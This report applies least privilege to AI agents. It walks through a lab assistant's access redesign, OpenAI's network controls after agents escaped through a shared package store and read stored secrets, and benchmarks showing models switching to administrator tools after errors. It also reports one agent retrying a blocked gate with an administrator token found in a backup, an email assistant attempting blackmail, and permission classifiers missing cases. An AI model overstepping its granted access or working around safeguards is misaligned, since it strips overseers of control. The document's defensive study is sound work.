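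If the assistant needs a 61st file or one from an excluded folder, the researcher gets a request with the file's name. For a file in a partner's folder, the researcher may also have to check the contract, because the partner owns the data.

For code, the assistant gets read access to only the project's repository, for one hour. The tool holds the access token and keeps it out of the model's context. Before granting access, the administrator scans the repository and its history for passwords and keys and replaces any that turn up. Otherwise, a password or key left there might give the assistant access to other repositories, as happened with the old script.

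The summary doesn't need any commercial databases, so the assistant gets access to none. When a later task needs one, such as checking a supplier's finances, the assistant gets a tool for that database alone. The tool accepts a company's name and returns up to 25 records with the five fields the task requires. If the licence forbids using the data to identify individuals, the administrator can also block the tool in any session where the assistant has opened files about study participants, so that the software enforces that part of the licence.

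| Resource | Original access | New access without approval | The summary needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files, read in full | 2,000,000 | 60 | 40 |
| Code repositories | 600 | 1 | 1 |
| Commercial databases | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000,605 | 61 | 41 |

The excess falls from 2,000,564 permissions to 20, but that comparison makes the new design look slightly better than it is. The assistant can read only 60 files per task, but it can choose them from 95% of the store. If a salary list were saved in the wrong folder, the assistant could still find and open it. Over 1,000 tasks a year, it could read up to 60,000 different files, or 3% of the original store. The design greatly reduces how much one bad session can expose, but it does less to protect any particular file outside the excluded folders.

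The limit of 60 is a guess that the laboratory would have to adjust. If one task in ten needs more, 1,000 tasks a year would produce 100 requests, or about two a week, and the researchers might read them. With a limit of 30, every summary of this size would trigger a request, and the researchers would soon approve them without looking.

To satisfy the Rule of Two, the assistant also can't send anything out during the session. It shows its summary to the researcher, who decides where the summary goes.

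### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident shows how least privilege applies to a network. OpenAI's package store had given agents in supposedly separate environments a place they could all write to. Saltzer and Schroeder had also advised designers to minimise mechanisms like this, which many users share and all depend on.

Withdrawing the store's shared credential didn't keep the agents off the internet, so OpenAI designed its later changes on the assumption that some part of the system will fail.

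OpenAI writes in its technical report that it is restricting outbound connections across its research clusters to a short list of approved destinations. Technical controls bar high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system. These workloads can access only stored copies of web pages, through a service they may use only when a task needs it. Other research workloads can use the service to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves the case.

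Blocking indirect routes is probably the most important of these changes, because the agents in July got out through the package store. OpenAI now has to check each service an agent can reach to see what that service can reach in turn, which is the same search as following every credential.

High-risk code must also run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the code from the real one. Two independent sets of controls limit the code's network connections, one around the virtual machine and the other around the whole cluster. OpenAI is adding controls to stop a workload from changing its own network limits. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still use, and developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses.

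This is OpenAI's own account from late August 2026, and it describes several of the changes as still in progress. The plan for the research infrastructure focuses much more on networks and isolation than on credentials. Agents read many of OpenAI's stored secrets in July, so it would be useful to know how many each workload can read now.

### What governments advise

Official guidance in 2026 mostly applies older security rules to agents. The most detailed is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It says organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

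The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and an entry in a register, and systems to refuse any unregistered agent or key. An agent's permissions should cover only its approved tasks. It shouldn't be able to change its own permissions, and it should delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and the system records who granted what. The agencies also recommend giving an agent little access at first, extending it gradually, and reducing it automatically when the agent does something unexpected.

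One of the agencies' examples shows why it matters which files an agent can write to. A company gives an agent write access to the whole file system so that it can install security patches. An employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs, although the employee isn't in the group allowed to delete them. The agent needed write access to install patches, but limiting that access to the folders that patches change would have protected the logs. The agencies separately advise giving agents no write access to logs.

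In another example, a system checks an agent's permissions only at startup. An attacker later takes over one of the agent's components and exploits the old approval. The agencies therefore want a fresh check for each action, and Surapani and colleagues recommend the same.

In February 2026, the American standards institute NIST published a draft for comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. Because it is only a draft, it doesn't require anything of laboratories.

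In a later post, NIST warns that people commonly give agents their own personal and work credentials. The privacy software company Captain Compliance summarizes the post in *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, which lists familiar remedies: a separate identity, short-lived credentials and permissions that match the task. The summary also recommends saving human approval for rare, high-impact steps, because people who get a request every two minutes will approve it to make the requests stop.

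The national agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is the hardest advice for a laboratory to follow. Taken literally, it would bar an agent from using the donor database even to prepare the annual donor report, however narrow the agent's permissions. It would also rule out much of the work that AI developers already give their agents, including research on the next model. The agencies' more specific advice is easier to adopt, and laboratories that ignore the general rule need it more.

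## What tests of least privilege show, and where it falls short

An administrator can rarely remove every permission an agent doesn't need, so agents will often have to choose between a weaker tool and a stronger one. If they reliably chose the weaker tool whenever it was good enough, surplus permissions would be much less dangerous.

### Which tool agents choose

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gives an agent a task and six tools, any one of which can complete it. Three are ordinary tools, and three are more powerful ones that, for example, use administrator rights or skip an approval step. Two AI models and a team of human reviewers checked that the ordinary tools were sufficient.

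The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a message that a service is briefly unavailable, but a second call to the same tool succeeds. The powerful tools always work. An agent has five turns, and its choice counts as over-privileged if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In one scenario, a user asked for a student to be enrolled in a biology course. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, got one error from the advising system and immediately enrolled the student with an administrator's tool that bypassed the usual checks.

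Most of these choices followed an error. For GPT-5.2, about 90% did. In 5 scenarios it picked a powerful tool first, in 13 it picked one after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 it picked one after two had failed. The agent at PocketOS also looked for a stronger credential after something had stopped working.

The models most often took administrator authority or skipped a safety check, and least often acted on more people or systems than the task required. Rates of reading more data than necessary ranged from 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B.

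The problem persists in newer models. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes another benchmark that showed substantial over-privilege among ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

### Training agents to use less

General safety training doesn't reliably teach models this restraint. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model also became much less harmful, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Enrolling a student is a harmless request, so training a model only to refuse harmful ones doesn't teach it to limit the privileges it uses for that task.

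Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers first showed models good examples, then rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised them for using a powerful tool too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Across the three models they trained, scores on general tests fell by at most 3.3 points.

Some of this improvement may not carry over to real work, where a service can stay broken for hours. In both training and the test, each ordinary tool failed once and then worked, so the models could have learned only that a second try succeeds.

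### Labels and instructions

An agent may also choose a powerful tool because it doesn't realise how powerful it is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* tests this on eight models, using the same 544 scenarios. In some runs, the researchers added a label to each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10". In others, they instead told the agent to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry tools at the same level before moving up. They also tested the label and the instruction together, and an irrelevant label about response times.

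Privilege labels cut Qwen3.5-397B's rate of over-privileged choices from 38.4% to 19.1%. An irrelevant label didn't reduce the rate for any model, so agents were responding to the information about privilege and not just to the extra text.

But this measure excludes any use of a powerful tool after the agent has tried each ordinary tool once, even though every ordinary tool would have worked on a second call. When the researchers counted any use of a powerful tool, the labels lowered Qwen3.5's rate only from 77.2% to 73.0%. In a typical case, the model with labels tried each of the three ordinary tools once, got three errors and then used the same powerful tool it would have used without labels.

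The original measure therefore badly understates how often agents end up using the powerful tool. Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice in 18.0% of scenarios by that measure, but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%.

The table shows the share of scenarios that each model completed without any powerful tool.

| Model | Nothing added | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
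| Qwen3-30B | 11.8% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Every model did better with the instruction than with the labels, although Llama did best with neither. Adding the labels to the instruction helped five models further, but GPT-5.2, Claude and Llama did worse with both than with the instruction alone. Claude's low scores partly reflect caution, since it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which a laboratory might well prefer.

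The simulation forces an error on every ordinary tool, which is much harsher than normal work. When nothing failed, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in only 8.1% of scenarios, compared with 70.4% when the first calls failed. A simple precaution, which the researchers didn't test, might be for the software around the model to retry failed calls automatically, so that the agent never sees most temporary errors.

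Simon Parkinson led both this study and the proposal for elastic budgets, which would work better if agents responded to visible prices. The study's conclusion that labels can't replace enforcement is more credible because it doesn't support his own proposal.

### Limits outside the model

Enforcement is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the agent's choice. Iyer and Babu built a system that hides risky tools until a trusted source authorises them, and tested it on seven models with 240 attempted attacks on each. With a simpler filter that ignored risk, 25% of the attacks led to a high-risk call. With their system, none did, and the agents still completed every task that needed an authorised high-risk action. The average task used about 17% more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

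The drop to zero shows that an agent can't call a tool the software withholds, but it is little evidence of how well the models resist attacks. All seven scored exactly 25% with the simpler filter because it exposed the dangerous tool in 20 of the 80 test tasks, and every model used the tool when told to. The tools were also simulated, and the test didn't measure how often a real administrator would label tools correctly.

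A model can also choose the tools in advance. *AgentDojo*'s designers included a filter in which a model reads the task and picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares it with three other defences on 76 tasks:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks |
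|---|---|---|
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 40.2% | Not known |
| Repeating the user's request | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| A classifier that detects injected instructions | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| The tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% |

Without any defence, the agent completed 67.1% of tasks, so the filter stopped most attacks without measurably reducing the number of tasks completed. But the agent was a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models resist these attacks much better on their own. The filter also can't stop an attack that needs only the tools the task needs.

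In one scenario in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), agents used a more powerful tool than necessary in 40% of runs. A fixed list of permitted tools cut this to zero but also reduced task success by 10%.

Other systems set limits for each step or each task. AgenTRIM restricts which tools an agent can see at each step. The AuthBench benchmark tests whether a model can do the administrator's job of writing the smallest sufficient set of permissions before a task begins. Parkinson and colleagues note that permissions estimated in advance can be too narrow or too broad. Anthropic has described an example of overly broad permissions from its own staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent. A user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. An automatic check blocked the change.

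### What a 93% approval rate means

When a task needs more access than the limits allow, the usual fallback is to ask a person. The 93% approval rate in the previous section is for Claude Code users and comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

Neither figure shows how many approvals were mistakes. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. But an approval rate does show the maximum share of requests that reviews could have stopped. Users who approve 97% of requests refuse 3%, so if more than 3% were dangerous, users approved some of them.

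Much better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, Anthropic replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automatic classifier, which reviews actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). People caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

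Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and someone protecting a real database would presumably read more carefully. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not want it to overwrite the project's history.

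That version of the classifier also let the agent read files unchecked. It could stop some harmful changes and transfers, but it was no substitute for limiting what the agent could read.

By November 2026, the classifier was the default mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Many organisations also require human approval less often. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, describes a survey of 1,100 people who make decisions about IT and security. Of these, 70% said that AI could now act without a person's approval in some cases where it would have needed it a year before.

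If fewer people approve actions in advance, organisations depend more on finding mistakes afterwards. In the same survey, 84% said they had visibility into how AI uses their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The second figure is probably the better estimate because the question was more specific, although both are self-reported. About a quarter of respondents chose explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, the lowest share for any option.

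### "Tight permissions make agents less useful"

Limiting an AI system's access sometimes reduces the number of tasks it completes. CaMeL's completion rate was 13 to 22 percentage points lower on one benchmark, and a list of permitted tools also reduced completion somewhat. The loss depends heavily on how well the limits fit the task. On its default setting, Iyer and Babu's system failed none of the tasks that needed an authorised high-risk action, but it failed half of them on another setting because it did not favour the longer, safer route enough.

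Least privilege allows a program everything its job needs, so a limit that blocks necessary work isn't really least privilege. But this doesn't help administrators much, because the limits they set in practice will sometimes be wrong.

A better answer is to weigh the work lost to narrower permissions against the harm they prevent. Suppose they cause 100 of a laboratory's 1,000 tasks a year to fail, and each failure takes up an hour of a researcher's time. Losing those 100 hours a year is reasonable if it prevents one leak of the donor database every few years, but not if it only protects raw instrument output that nobody wants. The objection is therefore a good reason to set tighter limits around sensitive data than elsewhere, but not to give the agent access to everything.

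### "Nobody knows in advance what an agent will need"

This objection exposes a gap in the principle of least privilege, which assumes that each task has one smallest sufficient set of permissions. Often there is more than one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. On Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's email, files and calendars, 29.8–33.3% of tasks had more than one such set, compared with 3.2% for Google. The alternative sets always allowed different operations.

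Suppose an agent has to find out when a colleague is free, and either her calendar or the meeting invitations in her mailbox would be enough. Least privilege rules out granting access to both, but access to either one alone satisfies it, so someone has to judge which would do less harm. Most people would probably choose the calendar. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access, but the experiment with paid testers gives little reason to think that person will examine them closely.

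For repeated tasks, testing can show some of the permissions an agent needs. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for coding agents that removes one permission at a time and reruns the task. If the result still passes its tests, the agent did not need that permission for that task.

The method can mislead when one permission can substitute for another. The agent could find a meeting time with either the calendar or the mailbox, so testing each separately would mark both as unnecessary, even though the agent needs one of them. The method also depends on a reliable test of the result. Programs are easier to check than summaries, because a program can be run against its tests, while a summary can look good even if it leaves out an experiment.

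Not knowing what access an agent will need is still a poor reason to start with broad access and narrow it later. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organisations plan to tighten permissions once they understand an agent better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio benefits from such warnings, but GitHub's old default also persisted.

### "A capable agent will find a way around the limits"

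OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions by using flaws in the package store that was meant to contain them. The guarantees in these designs all assume that the enforcing software works. Iyer and Babu explicitly assume that an agent can't call a tool their system has hidden, and Parkinson and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover undeclared credentials and channels.

Agents sometimes try to get past access controls. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a small test of four coding agents. One, running on a DeepSeek model, tried to reach an address for purging a calendar, and a gate refused it seven times. The agent reported that it had tried every credential it had, including an administrator's token from a backup file. It never got through, but it would have if the gate had accepted that token.

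Such persistence was rare. Agents without a gate crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs under a neutral rules file. The study was too small to settle its main questions.

An agent that can keep trying is more likely to find a flaw, so it needs isolation and monitoring. A limit on repeated refusals would also help. Anthropic's classifier, for example, hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. But the possibility of a flaw is a poor reason to grant more access, because an agent that gets past one barrier can still do less if the credentials it finds are narrow. This happened with one of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face.

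A more worrying version of the objection is that a refusal might encourage an agent to look for another way in, just as temporary errors led many agents to use more powerful tools. An agent may treat a clear refusal as a reason to stop, or it may respond as it would to a broken tool. ToolPrivBench can't settle this because it deliberately excludes errors such as "permission denied".

### "Permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result"

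Suppose an agent is allowed to edit draft reports but not publish them. At midnight each day, a separate program publishes any draft marked "final". If the agent can mark a draft as final, it can get a report published without having permission to publish. An administrator who checked only the agent's permissions would miss this.

The ceiling that Parkinson and colleagues propose blocks some dangerous combinations within a session. They acknowledge that it can't track data once it passes to an unrelated user or program, as the draft does here when it goes to the midnight publisher. That requires flow control or a check on the published result.

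Narrower permissions would help in this example, since the administrator could stop the agent from marking drafts as final. But they can't help when the task needs every permission involved, as it did for the simulated email assistant that attempted blackmail. Such cases need other safeguards, such as monitoring or a check on outgoing messages, either of which might have stopped that assistant. Least privilege still limits how many combinations are possible.

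### What a fair test would measure

Most tests focus on how many attacks a system stops and how many tasks it completes. *AgentDojo* (2024), for example, measures how many ordinary tasks an agent solves when it is not under attack, how many it solves correctly when it is, and how many attacks succeed. A system could do well on all three measures even if it interrupted its user 40 times a day.

Wrongful refusals can matter even when they are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier performs as well as Anthropic's did in its earlier test. Out of 10,000 actions, it would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so about five in six of its refusals would be mistakes. If a person had to review every refusal, they would soon learn to approve the blocked actions.

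A test of a system that asks for approval should include the person who gives it, because counting the requests doesn't show whether anyone reads them. The fairest way is to slip in a few dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, preferably late in the day and during the person's own work.

Safeguards vary widely in how they affect the time agents take. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, a list of permitted tools added about 36 seconds, while filtering content added nearly 54 minutes because of repeated retries. Checking actions against a policy saved about three and a half minutes because agents spent less time exploring.

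A test of least privilege should run the agent with the limits in place. Some researchers instead take records of unrestricted runs and work out which steps a limit would have blocked. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* notes that this can mislead in both directions, because a blocked agent may find another legitimate way to finish the task or may get around the block. *Permission Denied* (2026) proposes a suitable design, which adds operating-system limits on networks, files and administrator rights to an existing coding benchmark and compares success and cost with unrestricted runs.

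Test tasks should include harmless requests as well as attacks. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) argues that tests built around attackers miss agents that exceed their authority on ordinary jobs, such as tidying up files. The test setting also matters, and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that nobody has tested runtime policy checks in software repositories, where documentation often contains real commands. A check that treats every command in a document as an attack would be useless there.

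The invented laboratory could test its redesigned assistant this way by running 200 old summary requests twice, once with the original access and once with the new limits. Researchers would compare the summaries without knowing which was which, and count missing results. The laboratory would also record how often the assistant asked for a file it needed, how long each task took, and how many planted requests for unnecessary partner files the researchers approved. An administrator who hadn't watched the runs would then use only the logs to try to list every file the assistant had opened.
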